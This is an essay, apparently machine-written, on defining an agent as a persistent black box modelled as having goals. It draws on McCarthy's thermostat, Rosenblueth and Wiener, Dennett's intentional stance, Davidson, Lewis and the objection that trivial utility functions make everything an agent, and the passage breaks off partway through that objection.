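# Agents as persistent black boxes modelled as having goals: a behavioural definition of agency

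## What the definition says and what it leaves open

In philosophy, economics and computer science, an agent is broadly something that acts, but people have long disagreed about which things act and which merely move or react. One short answer is that an agent is something that persists over time and that we treat as a black box and model as having goals. This definition is behavioural because it refers only to what a system does or would do, given its inputs. A structural definition requires certain parts or processes inside the system, such as a model of the world or a procedure that searches through possible plans.

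The definition combines wording by different authors from wartime cybernetics, 1990s software engineering and artificial intelligence textbooks. These parts fit together less smoothly than they seem to in the one-line version.

### A thermostat, described twice

The standard small example is a room thermostat. McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, took one that switches the heat off when the room is a degree above the setting, switches it on when the room is a degree below, and otherwise leaves the heat as it is. Suppose the dial stands at 20 °C. Writing $T_t$ for the temperature at time $t$ and $h_t$ for the signal to the furnace, the rule is:

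$$h_t = \begin{cases} \text{off} & \text{if } T_t \ge 21 \\ \text{on} & \text{if } T_t \le 19 \\ h_{t-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The temperature is the thermostat's input and the signal is its output. At 20 degrees the current temperature does not determine the output, because the heat may be on or off depending on which threshold the room crossed last. A full description of a system's behaviour therefore has to map its whole history of inputs and outputs to its next output. This mapping is the system's policy, and it also covers situations that never arise, such as a living room at 45 degrees. A device model is a description, like the switching rule, that predicts behaviour directly from inputs without referring to goals.

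McCarthy then described the same thermostat again, ascribing to it one goal, that the room should be OK, and three possible beliefs: that the room is too cold, too hot, or OK. From this description, anyone who knows what furnaces do can work out that the thermostat will call for heat when it believes the room is too cold. This is a goal model, which predicts behaviour from what the system is trying to bring about and what it is taken to believe. McCarthy ascribed no other beliefs to the thermostat, such as beliefs about whether the heat is on or who won the battle of Waterloo.

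A goal can also be expressed as a utility function, which scores outcomes or histories by how well they satisfy the goal. For the thermostat, a score of 1 for every minute between 19 and 21 degrees and 0 for every other minute comes close to matching the switching rule. But a goal model can get the details wrong, just as a device model can. A score that rises as the room gets nearer to 20 seems just as natural but matches the rule less closely. On a cold day, with the furnace running and the room at 20.5, switching off would score higher, but the thermostat keeps heating until 21.

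McCarthy admitted that ascribing beliefs to a thermostat has modest benefit, and that he was partly trying to provoke. But he did point out one real gain, which is that the same goal and beliefs describe thermostats that work quite differently, such as one with a bending metal strip and one with a digital sensor. The goal model therefore varies less across thermostats than the mechanism does.

### Persistence and the black box

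Pursuing a goal takes time, so an agent must last long enough to continue what it starts. One click of a thermostat fits almost any explanation of the device's behaviour, while a winter of clicks fits far fewer. The word "persistent" comes from software. Smith, Cypher and Spohrer, in a 1994 definition reproduced in the course notes *3 agents*, called an agent a "persistent software entity dedicated to a specific purpose". *A Systematic Approach to Artificial Agents* (2009) explains that persistence separates agents from subroutines, the pieces of code that a program calls for one job and that end when it is done.

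Not everyone drew the line there. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a survey of the field, quote Genesereth and Ketchpel, who thought agents could be as simple as subroutines but typically had "some sort of persistent control". Philosophers also use the word for something else. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, calls a system persistent when it compensates for disturbances and so stays on course towards an outcome, as a falcon does when its prey swerves. In the definition under discussion, persistence means only remaining the same system over the period in which it is credited with goals. (What makes a thermostat with a new sensor the same thermostat is a separate puzzle.)

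A black box is a system described only by its inputs and outputs, so the clause can apply even when someone knows how the system works inside. McCarthy gave reasons to describe a program by its beliefs and goals even when its complete listing is available. Its current state may be hard to observe, a full simulation might be a billion times too slow, and ascribing goals to it may yield general statements about the program that no finite number of simulations would.

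The black-box method predates software agents. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed studying any object through its output (any change it produces in its surroundings) and the relation of that output to its input (any outside event that modifies the object), deliberately leaving out its internal organisation. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the essay to Wiener and Bigelow's war work on an anti-aircraft predictor, a device for forecasting where an enemy plane would be when a shell reached it.

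Rosenblueth and his co-authors wanted to rescue the idea of purpose, which had lost credibility because people took it to imply causes that come after their effects. They called behaviour purposeful when it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". They counted a target-seeking torpedo as purposeful, but not a clock, whose orderly movement leads to no particular final condition, or a gun, which its owner can fire at random.

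However, they sometimes relied on what was inside the box. Their torpedo counts as intrinsically purposeful because of its target-seeking mechanism, and they treated the purpose of a voluntary human act as a physiological fact, not a matter of interpretation. Their classification also depends on where the object ends. They classed an object as passive if it only controls energy outside it, as a soaring bird does. Taken strictly, that makes a thermostat on the wall passive, but a thermostat and furnace together active. Inputs and outputs presuppose a boundary between the system and its environment, and the one-line definition does not specify one.

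By the 1990s computer scientists had two notions of agent. What Wooldridge and Jennings called the weak notion defines an agent as a computer system that operates without direct intervention, communicates with other agents, responds to changes in its environment and takes the initiative in pursuit of goals. The stronger notion adds that the system is "either conceptualised or implemented" in terms usually applied to people, such as belief, intention and obligation. Lind (2001) wrote in *Issues in Agent-oriented Software Engineering* that the weak notion needs only a black-box view, while the strong notion forces a white-box view because the beliefs and intentions must be represented explicitly in the code.

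Lind's version of the strong notion is stricter than the original, in which the word "conceptualised" allows for a system that its engineers only describe in mental terms. The behavioural definition is close to the original strong notion. It combines the weak notion's outside view with some of the strong notion's vocabulary, and it drops the requirements for sociability and initiative, which a thermostat probably wouldn't meet.

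The last part of the definition is that having goals is a feature of how an agent is described. In *Agents Situated in Environments*, a section of their textbook on artificial intelligence, Poole and Mackworth say that calling an agent purposive is "a modeling assumption" that suits some applications and not others. A modeller may treat a drug-sniffing dog as purposive and another dog as part of the environment. Their thermostat has embedded preferences, such as keeping the room pleasant, though it arguably does not know that it has them. Online discussion of AI has expressed the same idea through an image, in which calling something an agent amounts to treating it as a black box with a utility function printed on the outside.

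### Three readings of "modelled as having goals"

The phrase "modelled as having goals" does not specify who does the modelling or what standard the model must meet. It can be read as at least three different definitions.

On the *actual* reading, a system is an agent when someone does model it as having goals. Shoham (1993) held a view of this kind, writing in *Agent-oriented programming* that "agenthood is in the mind of the programmer". For Shoham, a component is an agent because someone has chosen to analyse and control it in mental terms. This is sensible for his purpose, which was to propose a style of programming. Lind liked the view for a similar reason, having watched software designers waste time arguing over whether some component was "really" an agent. As an account of what agents are, however, it has the odd implication that a thermostat became an agent when somebody first described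 it as having goals, and that a fox nobody has ever thought about is not an agent.

On the *possible* reading, it is enough that the system can be modelled as having goals. Rosenblueth and colleagues' "may be interpreted" takes this form, as does a LessWrong reference entry that defines an agent as anything that "can be viewed as" perceiving its environment and acting on it. Nobody has to actually model the system for it to be an agent, but almost anything qualifies. Shoham granted that anything can be described in mental terms, even a light switch, which can be treated as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes that we want it to. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) note in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that even a broken thermostat whose output never changes from 20 degrees fits the goal "set the temperature to 20°" perfectly well. Rosenblueth and colleagues clearly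 wanted a narrower definition, since they excluded clocks, but they conceded that their wording was vague.

The *comparative* reading requires that a goal model be the best model of the system. Wooldridge and Jennings concluded that an agent is a system "most conveniently described by the intentional stance", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. This reading excludes the light switch. Describing the switch as having beliefs is coherent but, as Shoham said, gains us nothing, because we understand the mechanism well enough to have a simpler description. McCarthy similarly preferred the most economical ascription of beliefs that accounts for the behaviour, which gives stones no beliefs.

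Much then depends on what "best" means. Wooldridge and Jennings move in one sentence from the most convenient description to the simplest consistent one, but these can differ. Simplicity seems to depend only on the description and the system, whereas convenience also depends on who is describing. For a heating engineer, the switching rule is short and complete, and a goal adds nothing to it. A tenant who has never heard of the two-degree band can predict the radiators well enough from "it keeps the room at about 20". On this reading, the thermostat is a borderline case, which is reasonable.

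Which objections matter depends on the reading. The objection that everything would count as an agent is very serious for the possible reading but much weaker against the comparative one. The objection that agency would be up to us applies directly to the actual reading, and also to the comparative one if "best" means "most convenient".

### Mechanism and effectiveness

The definition does not specify mechanism, the internal parts and processes that produce the behaviour. Suppose a metal-strip thermostat and an elaborate one, which models the house and computes the consequences of each signal before sending it, would give the same output after every possible history. They then have the same policy, so a behavioural definition must treat them alike. The test cases on the wiki page *Comparison of terms related to agency* include a less contrived pair, a chess program that only searches a tree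 of moves and a trained system that plays the video game Pong without an explicit model. Their mechanisms differ greatly, but "it is trying to win" is an adequate first prediction for either.

Some researchers think it is a mistake to leave this open. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that inferring agency only from outward behaviour is circular, because behaviour then becomes the de facto marker of agency. We then risk mistaking mimicry for agency and assigning moral responsibility where none belongs. A defender can accept that behaviour becomes the marker, since a behavioural definition is meant to make behaviour the criterion. The worry about mimicry is harder to dismiss for anyone who wants the word "agent" to have moral significance.

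The fact that we observe only behaviour is not enough to justify leaving mechanism out of the definition. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, attributes this argument to the philosopher Ernest Nagel, who preferred a behavioural account of goal-directedness to the biologist Ernst Mayr's account in terms of an internal programme, because we cannot see the programme. Okasha replies that how we can tell whether something is goal-directed is a separate question from what makes it goal-directed. Leaving mechanism out therefore needs a different justification, such as how well goal models work across systems with very different internal mechanisms.

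The other open question is effectiveness, meaning how reliably, and in how wide a range of circumstances, a system achieves the goals attributed to it. On a very cold night, a thermostat in a house with an undersized furnace might call for heat until morning while the room sinks to 15 degrees. It is failing at its goal, but the goal model still predicts every signal it sends. When McCarthy's house once got too hot upstairs, he asked whether one of the thermostats held a false belief. None did. A controller had tried to shut off the hot water, but the valve was stuck. He would even say that a thermostat with cut wires knows the room is too cold, because saying so helps whoever has to repair it.

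Failure can also come from the system's own design. Rosenblueth and colleagues described a machine that steers towards a moving light, overshoots, corrects too hard and swings ever wider until it misses altogether. Tugby points out that theories that infer goals from observed successes have trouble with such cases, because a system that never reaches its goal leaves no successes to observe. Defining agency by the policy can avoid this problem, because the policy includes what the thermostat would do with a bigger furnace. But if a device fails at everything in no particular pattern, there is no reason to model it as having a goal, at least on the comparative reading.

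### Two other uses of the word

In one common use, "agency" means effectiveness. The entry on agency at LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of AI takes place, defines it as effectively acting with an environment to achieve one's goals, and contrasts it with blindly executing cached routines. Agency in this sense comes in degrees, and one can lack it for external reasons, as in the entry's example of a child who is granted no freedom to act. Under the behavioural definition, that child is still an agent, because goals explain much of what the child does and says. A thermostat has next to no agency in the LessWrong sense because it only runs a fixed routine, even when it is usefully modelled as having a goal.

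The software industry's notion of an "AI agent" is closer to a structural one. In *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) settled on the definition that an LLM agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". An LLM is a large language model, and the tools are actions, such as running a search, that the model can request. The surrounding software carries out each request and feeds the result back to the model until a stopping condition ends the loop. Willison, a programmer who had earlier crowdsourced 211 definitions of the word, wanted one that engineers could use without having to ask each other what they meant. Agreement was still incomplete in October of that year, when Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI was describing an agent much more loosely, as a system that can do work independently on behalf of the user.

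The tools-in-a-loop definition mentions a goal, but whether a system qualifies depends mostly on its parts. The definition excludes thermostats and chess programs, no matter how well "it is trying to win" predicts a chess program's moves. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats agency as persistent, goal-directed computation, which is closer to the behavioural definition, but it also sets conditions on how the system produces its courses of action.

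Some of the everyday reluctance to call thermostats agents probably has a similar source. The forum post *Do we have a clear idea what we mean when I say agent?* denies agency to a robot vacuum cleaner, a troubleshooting guide, and an air conditioner whose thermostat cools the rooms to 22 degrees only when people are likely to be in. That air conditioner responds to its surroundings and has a target temperature, so a goal model of it is easy to write down. If it still doesn't seem to be an agent, either the goal model is not good enough to count or the person judging is considering what is inside the air conditioner.

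## Dennett's intentional systems and the definition compared

Daniel Dennett's account of intentional systems is the nearest thing in philosophy to the behavioural definition. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) defines an intentional system as anything whose behaviour people can at least sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. "Intentional" is the philosophers' word for the way beliefs and desires are about something, and doesn't mean "on purpose" here. Dennett spent decades on the question of how good a goal model has to be, and was still writing about intentional systems in 2007, in the handbook article *Intentional Systems Theory*.

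### Three ways to predict a chess computer

The physical stance predicts a system's behaviour from its physical state and the laws of nature. For a chess computer, that would mean following the electrical energy through the circuits until the machine prints a move, which is possible in principle but hopelessly impractical. People mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, such as predicting that the computer won't respond because it is unplugged.

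Someone taking the design stance ignores the physics and assumes that the system will behave as designed. An opponent who had the program could work out the reply by stepping through its instructions, provided that nothing broke. Such a prediction might treat transistors, multipliers or whole strategy-generating routines as the smallest working parts. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) gave the simpler example of an alarm clock. Unless the clock has been pumped full of liquid helium, almost anyone can predict when it will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

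By 1971 the best chess programs were already too complicated for their own designers to predict in this way. That left the opponent with the intentional stance, which works roughly as follows:

1. Decide to treat the computer as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe. It has information about the rules and about where every piece stands. It may also have information about its opponent, who perhaps cannot see four moves ahead.
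3. Work out what it ought to want, and how much: checkmate above all, then winning pieces and defending its own.
4. Find the move that best serves those goals given those beliefs, and predict that move.

Suppose the opponent leaves a knight where the computer can take it, but taking it would lose the computer a rook a few moves later. We predict that the computer will leave the knight alone, because it knows this and does not want to lose the rook. If it takes the knight anyway, we would naturally revise the second or third step. Perhaps it doesn't look that far ahead, or has seen an attack that is worth a rook. We give up the first step only when such revisions keep failing.

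The method rarely picks out a single move, but it is still useful because it can narrow the many legal moves in a typical position to perhaps half a dozen plausible ones. The intentional stance is also riskier than the design stance, since a flaw in the program can falsify the prediction even when the hardware works. Dennett did not think it mattered whether we say the computer has "beliefs" or "Intentional whatnots", because the calculation is the same. An opponent who dislikes this vocabulary can refuse to apply it to the computer "and accept its checkmates".

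### Where the definition and the account differ

Dennett's account and the behavioural definition largely agree about mechanism. An intentional prediction doesn't depend on any particular account of how a system is designed, so its success cannot confirm one. Dennett later separated two claims that people tend to confuse, and a behavioural definition needs only the first. The first is that human behaviour has a pattern that talk of beliefs and desires describes, which he thought nobody could seriously doubt. The second is that the brain contains a matching pattern, such as sentences in an inner code, which he thought was a good hypothesis that might turn out false.

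He did think that rich behaviour constrains mechanism in practice. Connect a simple thermostat's control unit to other sensors and switches and it could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing in the unit alone makes its states about temperature. Now give it an eye that recognises shivering people, some facts about Winnipeg in December, and the job of buying its own fuel. There is hardly anything left that it could be the controller for except the heating of a room, and its insides have had to become vastly more complicated along the way. (Whether a giant look-up table could produce the same behaviour without the complication is a separate dispute.)

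A clearer difference is that the one-line definition mentions only goals, while Dennett also requires beliefs. We can infer from a man standing under a tree that he believes it is raining only if we assume he wants to stay dry, and vice versa. Goals alone also lead to wrong predictions. In an example Dennett aimed at the behaviourist psychologist B. F. Skinner, we reward a man for pressing the button under the longer of two pictures, then show him the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make one line look longer than it is. If we model him only as trying to choose the longer line, we will predict that the illusion won't affect him. In fact he will press the button under the line that looks longer, and to predict that we need to say what he believes. The definition works only if "modelled as having goals" tacitly includes beliefs, as McCarthy's description of the thermostat did.

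Dennett also requires something close to rationality. One starts by assuming that the system is perfectly rational and revises downward when its behaviour falls short. A thermostat with an undersized furnace still does the sensible thing, so its failure to heat the room doesn't count against the assumption. Defects in the system's own design do, because each one needs a special exception, and with enough exceptions we are no longer predicting from the intentional stance. The light-seeking machine that Rosenblueth and his co-authors described, which overshoots and swings ever wider, is an awkward case because a rational light-seeker would not swing that way. An engineer would predict the swings from the feedback circuit. The behavioural definition can still count the machine as an agent that is bad at reaching the light, as long as the goal predicts something, such as the direction of each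 swing.

Dennett says little about persistence, perhaps because people, animals and chess computers obviously persist, but his method depends on it. His rule for ascribing beliefs is to assume that a system believes the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience so far has made available, so the system must have a past. A long record also rules out rival interpretations. Dennett illustrates this with a comparison from McCarthy, that the longer a coded message is, the less likely it is that two unrelated decipherings will both make sense of it.

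Dennett's standard is stricter than the *possible* reading of the definition, which requires only that somebody could model the system as having goals. An intentional system in the 1981 sense must be "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance. A lectern described as wanting to stay where it is fails, because we could already predict that it would stay put without attributing the desire. The standard is still broad, and Dennett was willing to apply the stance to clams and to apple trees that are cautious about concluding that spring has come. He even quoted an electrician who talked of protecting a water pump by showing lightning a more obvious way to the ground.

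### Davidson and Lewis

Dennett was one of several philosophers who held some form of interpretationism, the view that to have beliefs and desires is to be best interpreted as having them. Donald Davidson came to it through the study of language. He asked how someone could come to understand a speaker from scratch, knowing neither what the speaker believes nor what their words mean. A stranger who utters a sentence in the rain may mean that it is raining and be right, or may mean that it is dry and be wrong. Davidson's remedy was the principle of charity, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides into coherence and correspondence. Roughly, the interpreter should find the speaker consistent and mostly right about the world. In Davidson's words, we look for a theory that makes the speaker "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good".

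This makes rationality part of what it is to have beliefs, as Dennett also thought. But Davidson counted far fewer creatures as having beliefs. According to *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, he concluded that only creatures in communication with others can think. A fox would then have no beliefs, however well "it is after the hens" predicts where it goes. Anyone who uses Davidson's theory to support the behavioural definition has to either drop this part of it or accept that most things we model as having goals only behave as if they had them.

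David Lewis made the constraints on interpretation more exact in *Radical Interpretation* (1974). He imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and have to work out what he believes, desires and means. He proposed six principles that a solution should more or less satisfy. Four concern language, and the other two, charity and what he called rationalization, apply even to a creature that cannot speak.

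Lewis's charity is more forgiving than the crude kind. It does not require Karl to agree with us. It requires that he believe roughly what we would have believed given his evidence and training, mistakes included. The rationalization principle says that Karl's beliefs and desires must give him good reasons for what his body does, and Lewis spelled out "good reasons" with decision theory. In a simple form, each alternative piece of behaviour $b$ gets an expected utility

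$$EU(b) = \sum_s P(s \mid b)\,U(b, s)$$

where $s$ ranges over the ways things might turn out, $P$ measures how strongly Karl believes that they would turn out so if he did $b$, and $U$ measures how much he would like it. The behaviour that actually occurs should score at least as high as any alternative. By behaviour Lewis meant raw movement. That Karl's fingers follow a certain path counts, but that he signs a cheque does not, because "signing" already says something about what he intends. A behavioural definition needs the same discipline. If we describe a system's outputs as attempts to do something, we have put the goal in before we started looking for it.

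Rationalization alone constrains little, since nearly any movement is the best available under some choice of $P$ and $U$. Charity excludes the silly solutions by comparing Karl with us. That seems reasonable for people, but it is less clear what the comparison would mean for a thermostat, or for a machine whose evidence and "training" are nothing like a human life.

Lewis departs further than Dennett from treating the agent as a black box. His data include the state of every particle inside Karl, the person being interpreted, and in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983) he added that Karl's attitudes depend on what kind of thing Karl is. His example was a mass-produced pocket calculator. In a normal one, a certain hardware state is the state of having a particular number in register 17. In a faulty one, the same state functions differently, but Lewis said that a faulty calculator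 in that state still has that number in the register, because the best interpretation covers the whole production run.

Lewis's approach, applied to goals, gives different verdicts from the behavioural definition. Suppose a thermostat is built with its contacts reversed, so that it heats hot rooms and lets cold ones freeze. Under the behavioural definition, its goal is to drive the temperature to extremes, because that is what its own policy does. Lewis's approach judges it by the kind of device it is, so it counts as trying to keep the room at 20 degrees and failing completely. This matches how the owner would describe the fault, but the behavioural definition better predicts what will happen if the owner leaves the thermostat on.

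### The Martians

In 1971 Dennett wrote that a thing is an intentional system "only in relation to the strategies of someone" who wants to explain and predict it. This raises the worry that a clever enough observer could make an agent stop being an agent.

The philosopher Robert Nozick pressed the point with a thought experiment. He imagined Martians so intelligent that they understand us as well as engineers understand thermostats. They see Wall Street as a cloud of particles, from which they can calculate, days ahead, the ink marks that will record the closing Dow Jones average. They never think of anyone as wanting anything. It would seem to follow that we have no beliefs or desires from the Martians' point of view, and that we have them only from the point of view of people who can't make such calculations.

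Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing something perfectly objective. His example is a stockbroker who orders 500 shares of General Motors. The Martians predict the exact movements of his fingers on the telephone and the exact vibrations of his vocal cords. But indefinitely many other movements, by him or by someone else, would have placed the same order and had almost the same effect on the market. These movements are all ways of ordering 500 shares, and a Martian who doesn't know that has failed to see a real pattern.

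A defender of the Martians could say that they miss nothing, because given time they could correctly calculate what would have happened in every variant, such as the broker using his other hand or sending a colleague. It seems they could, so Dennett cannot reply that they would make a false prediction. They would still lack the generalisation that covers all the variants at once. The dispute is largely about whether that generalisation is a further fact about the world or only a convenient summary of facts they already have.

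Dennett tried to show how useful the summary is with an imagined prediction contest. A Martian and a human watch Mrs. Gardner answer her telephone. Her husband tells her he is bringing the boss to dinner, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that within an hour a car will stop on the drive and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but has to calculate every turn of the journey, including the braking that prevents a crash at a junction five miles away. The human's success would seem like magic to the Martian, because the human did none of these calculations.

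Dennett himself pointed out a flaw in this story. A Martian who competes against a human already treats that human as having beliefs and wanting to win. Dennett concluded that the Martians might fail to recognise us as intentional systems but must have the concept, since beings that observe, theorise and communicate must at least apply it to themselves.

### What makes a pattern real

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) took his definition of a "real pattern" from the mathematics of randomness. A body of data contains a pattern if some description of it is shorter than a complete list. He illustrated this with six pictures of 900 dots each. He generated them all with the same rule, ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, to make five black bars, but added different amounts of random noise.

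Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If only nine dots break the rule, we can state the rule and then the nine exceptions, at about 10 bits each, and save most of the cost. As the noise grows, the saving shrinks. When a random fraction $p$ of the dots has flipped, the cheapest way to record the exceptions takes about

$$900 \times \bigl[-p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)\bigr]$$

bits, plus a little for the rule. For $p = 0.25$ that is about 730, so the bars are still there, though only just worth mentioning. For $p = 0.5$ it is 900, and the rule saves nothing. Dennett's last picture was like this. He said that it came from the same program as the others, but there is no longer any pattern in it to find.

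On this test, a pattern is real if a shorter description of the data exists, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". This makes the account depend less on the observer. Data that look like static to us might contain real patterns that creatures with other senses could see.

Dennett used the Game of Life to show how a pattern of dots can be described as having goals. The game is a grid of cells that switch on and off by one simple rule about how many of their neighbours are on. Nothing is hidden, and anyone who applies the rule can predict the grid perfectly. Some patterns seem to crawl across it. No cell moves, but observers say that the same "glider" has moved southeast, so even what persists depends on the level of description. One could in principle build a working computer from gliders and similar parts, perhaps using trillions of cells, and have it play chess against itself. Someone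 who recognised the chess computer could predict its future by working out White's best move, while anyone else would have to update all those cells through several hundred thousand steps.

This is a good answer to the Martian objection. An observer of the Game of Life knows its physics perfectly, as the Martians know ours, and can still find the chess player in it. The answer also helps with the *comparative* reading of the definition, on which a system is an agent if a goal model is the best model of it. If "best" means "most accurate", physics is always the best model for the Martians, and nothing is an agent to them. If a goal model only has to predict a great deal for its length, the system can still count as an agent when a more accurate but much longer model exists.

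### Realist or instrumentalist

An instrumentalist about beliefs and goals holds that they are useful for prediction but does not claim that they exist. A realist holds that systems really have them. Dennett's critics disagreed about which he was. When he compared beliefs to centres of gravity, one reviewer objected that centres of gravity are only useful fictions, and another objected that they are perfectly real. Dennett was partly responsible for the confusion. According to Stich, in *Connectionism, Realism, and realism*, Dennett adopted the word "instrumentalism" for his view, later called that "a tactical error", and said that he had been a sort of realist all along.

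In his 1991 paper, Dennett places himself in the middle of a range of views on whether beliefs are real. Jerry Fodor thought they are real only if the pattern in behaviour comes from a matching pattern of structures in the brain. Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to find a pattern so much better that we would give up the idea of beliefs altogether. Richard Rorty, on Dennett's reading, thought the pattern existed only for the people who see it. Dennett replied that astrology also has a rich system of patterns and many satisfied users, but that nobody has ever got rich by betting on those patterns, only by selling them.

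Davidson's view was the closest to Dennett's, but the two disagreed about rival interpretations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes their common background, W. V. Quine's thesis that there is never a single correct way to settle what someone means and believes. Davidson compared two good interpretations to Fahrenheit and Celsius, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett thought this comparison understated how much two good interpretations can differ, since the two scales never disagree about how hot it is.

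Dennett's example was a woman called Ella and two people, Brown and Jones, who predict what she will do. Each has a compact theory of her beliefs and desires, is right far more often than chance, and treats the errors as noise. One day Brown predicts that she will kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Brown was right that time, but Jones may have been right in just as many of their other disagreements, and there may be no way to merge the two theories into a better one. Dennett said that in such a case there is no deeper fact about which theory describes her real beliefs, and the choice between them is up to the observer.

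That is a large concession, but it concerns which goals and beliefs Ella has. Neither Brown nor Jones has any reason to doubt that she is an agent, since some goal model predicts her behaviour very well. So whether something is an agent can be settled even when which particular goals it has is not.

Dennett ended by declining to say whether his view was realist or instrumentalist, because he found the view clearer than the labels. Millhouse (2021) thought it still unclear how realist the account is, and proposed a different test, on which a system really has a pattern if a short program can compute the interpretation that finds it there. One attraction of this test is that it takes into account how complex the interpretation is. If we needed an enormous code book to read chess moves into a field of flickering cells, we might suspect that the chess came from the code book rather than the cells.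 McCarthy took a less strict view in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), written before Dennett's 1981 paper was published. He wrote that concepts like belief are meaningful only in approximate theories, and that it is a mistake to demand a test for them in every possible state of the world.

### Relative to an observer, but not up to the observer

The LessWrong essay *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021) brought this debate to people who worry about whether AI systems will "be agents". It opens by stating that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent, but that there is an objective fact about how well the intentional stance models the system's behaviour from a given observer's point of view.

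How well a goal model works can depend on the observer and still be objective. Similarly, whether a book is readable depends on which languages the reader knows, but nobody can make a Hungarian novel readable by deciding that it is. The goal model may be more useful to the tenant and the switching rule to the heating engineer, but neither person decides how well a model works. Once we have fixed the system, the goal model and what the observer can see and calculate, the rate of correct predictions over the winter is an objective fact.

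But the second statement does not imply the first, and here the essay goes further than Dennett did in 1981. It concludes from the Martians that intentionality is "somewhat observer-relative", whereas Dennett told the story to resist that conclusion. It also suggests that a system stops looking like an agent once somebody understands its mechanism perfectly, or at least that the goal model becomes one option among several. Dennett called it intolerable that something should be a believer for one observer and not for a cleverer one. He argued that observers are free to choose whether to adopt the stance, but that how well it would work if they did is a fact that does not depend on their choice.

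Which of them is right about agency depends on what "best" means in the comparative reading. If it means "most convenient", the essay's first statement is true. If an agent is anything that has a short and highly predictive goal model, whether or not anyone has found it, then humans are agents even on a planet full of physicists. The second version is better because a system doesn't stop being an agent when somebody reads its source code.

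### Why seeing goals is not enough

People readily use goal models. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel published an experiment in which they showed 34 students a short silent film and asked them to write down what happened. In the film, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move in and around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. Only one student described it almost entirely in geometrical terms. Nearly all the others told a story about living beings, usually people, in which the large triangle was typically a bully and the other two were trying to get away.

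The students were partly right about the film. Someone who expects the large triangle to go after the disc will predict the next few seconds fairly well, and "it chases the disc" is a much shorter description than a list of positions. By the compression test, there is a real pattern on the screen. But the triangle has no inputs, and the goals that explain its movements belong to the people who made the film. If somebody painted the disc out, the triangle would move in exactly the same way. A goal model of the triangle covers its whole policy, including what it would do if the disc turned left, and is wrong about such cases.

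So a goal model can fit everything we have seen a system do and still be a bad model of it, because a pattern in a fixed record is not enough. This is also a reason to read Dennett's 1991 test together with his 1981 reply about the stockbroker, which was about what would have happened if the order had gone through differently.

People can also fail to see goals in a system that a goal model would describe well. Zoomed out far enough to fit on a screen, the chess player in the Game of Life would look like a faint glow, and hardly anybody would spontaneously think it wanted to protect its queen. We tend to see goals in behaviour like pursuit and avoidance. That tendency is useful evidence, since the creatures that chased our ancestors mostly did have goals, but it can't settle whether a goal model is good.

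### Does the observer have to be an agent first?

Defining agents as things that observers model as having goals seems to lead to a regress. Modelling something looks like a purposeful act, so the observer must also be an agent. By the definition, a second observer must then model the first as having goals, a third must model the second, and so on. Either the series of observers is infinite or one of them is an agent for some other reason, in which case the definition is incomplete.

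One answer is that people interpret themselves. Dennett held that beings who observe, predict and communicate inevitably view themselves as intentional systems, so the series of observers could end with someone who is her own observer. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* develops this into the claim that our sense of being agents comes from some parts of the mind applying the intentional stance to other parts, or to the whole. The beliefs and desires we find by introspection would then also be ascriptions, rather than something more genuine.

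That may be a good account of why we feel like agents, but it replaces the regress with a circular explanation. If I need to be an agent to interpret anything, I cannot become one by interpreting myself. Assigning the interpretation to a part of the mind helps only if that part can interpret without being an agent itself. Dennett had warned about this in 1971. A theory that posits messages inside the head also posits someone to read them. He called this a loan of intelligence, because the theorist must eventually explain how parts with no understanding do the reading.

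A better answer is that the definition doesn't need an actual observer. Lewis said explicitly that the all-knowing interpreter of Karl was only a way to dramatise the problem. He was asking how the physical facts about Karl settle what Karl believes, not how anyone could find that out. Understood the same way, "modelled as having goals" means that a good goal model of the system exists, just as a number can have a prime factor that nobody has calculated. A fox in an empty forest is then an agent, and so was the first animal that hunted another. The regress refutes only the *actual* reading of the definition, on which somebody has to do the modelling.

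## Whether everything would count as an agent

On the *possible* reading of the definition, a system is an agent if somebody could model it as having goals. This requires only that such a model exists, and there is a recipe for writing one for anything. If the recipe is legitimate, a stone is an agent, and we learn nothing about a thing from the fact that it is an agent.

### A recipe for goals

The objection runs as follows:

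1. Anything with inputs and outputs has a policy $\pi$, which gives its next output $\pi(h)$ after every history $h$.
2. For any policy, we can define a utility function that gives one point for the output the policy would produce and none for any other output $a$:

$$U_\pi(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(h) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

3. The system earns a point at every step. Nothing could do better, so it maximises $U_\pi$ perfectly.
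4. We can model whatever maximises a utility function as having the goal that the function expresses.

So we can model everything as having a goal.

For a stone on flat ground, the input is whether somebody has just kicked it, and the possible outputs are staying put, rolling left and rolling right. The stone's policy is to stay put unless kicked, and to roll away from the foot if kicked. Under the recipe, the stone gets a point for every minute it lies still undisturbed and for every roll in the right direction after a kick, so it always gets the maximum score. By the same method, a lump of wax has the goal of melting when it is warm.

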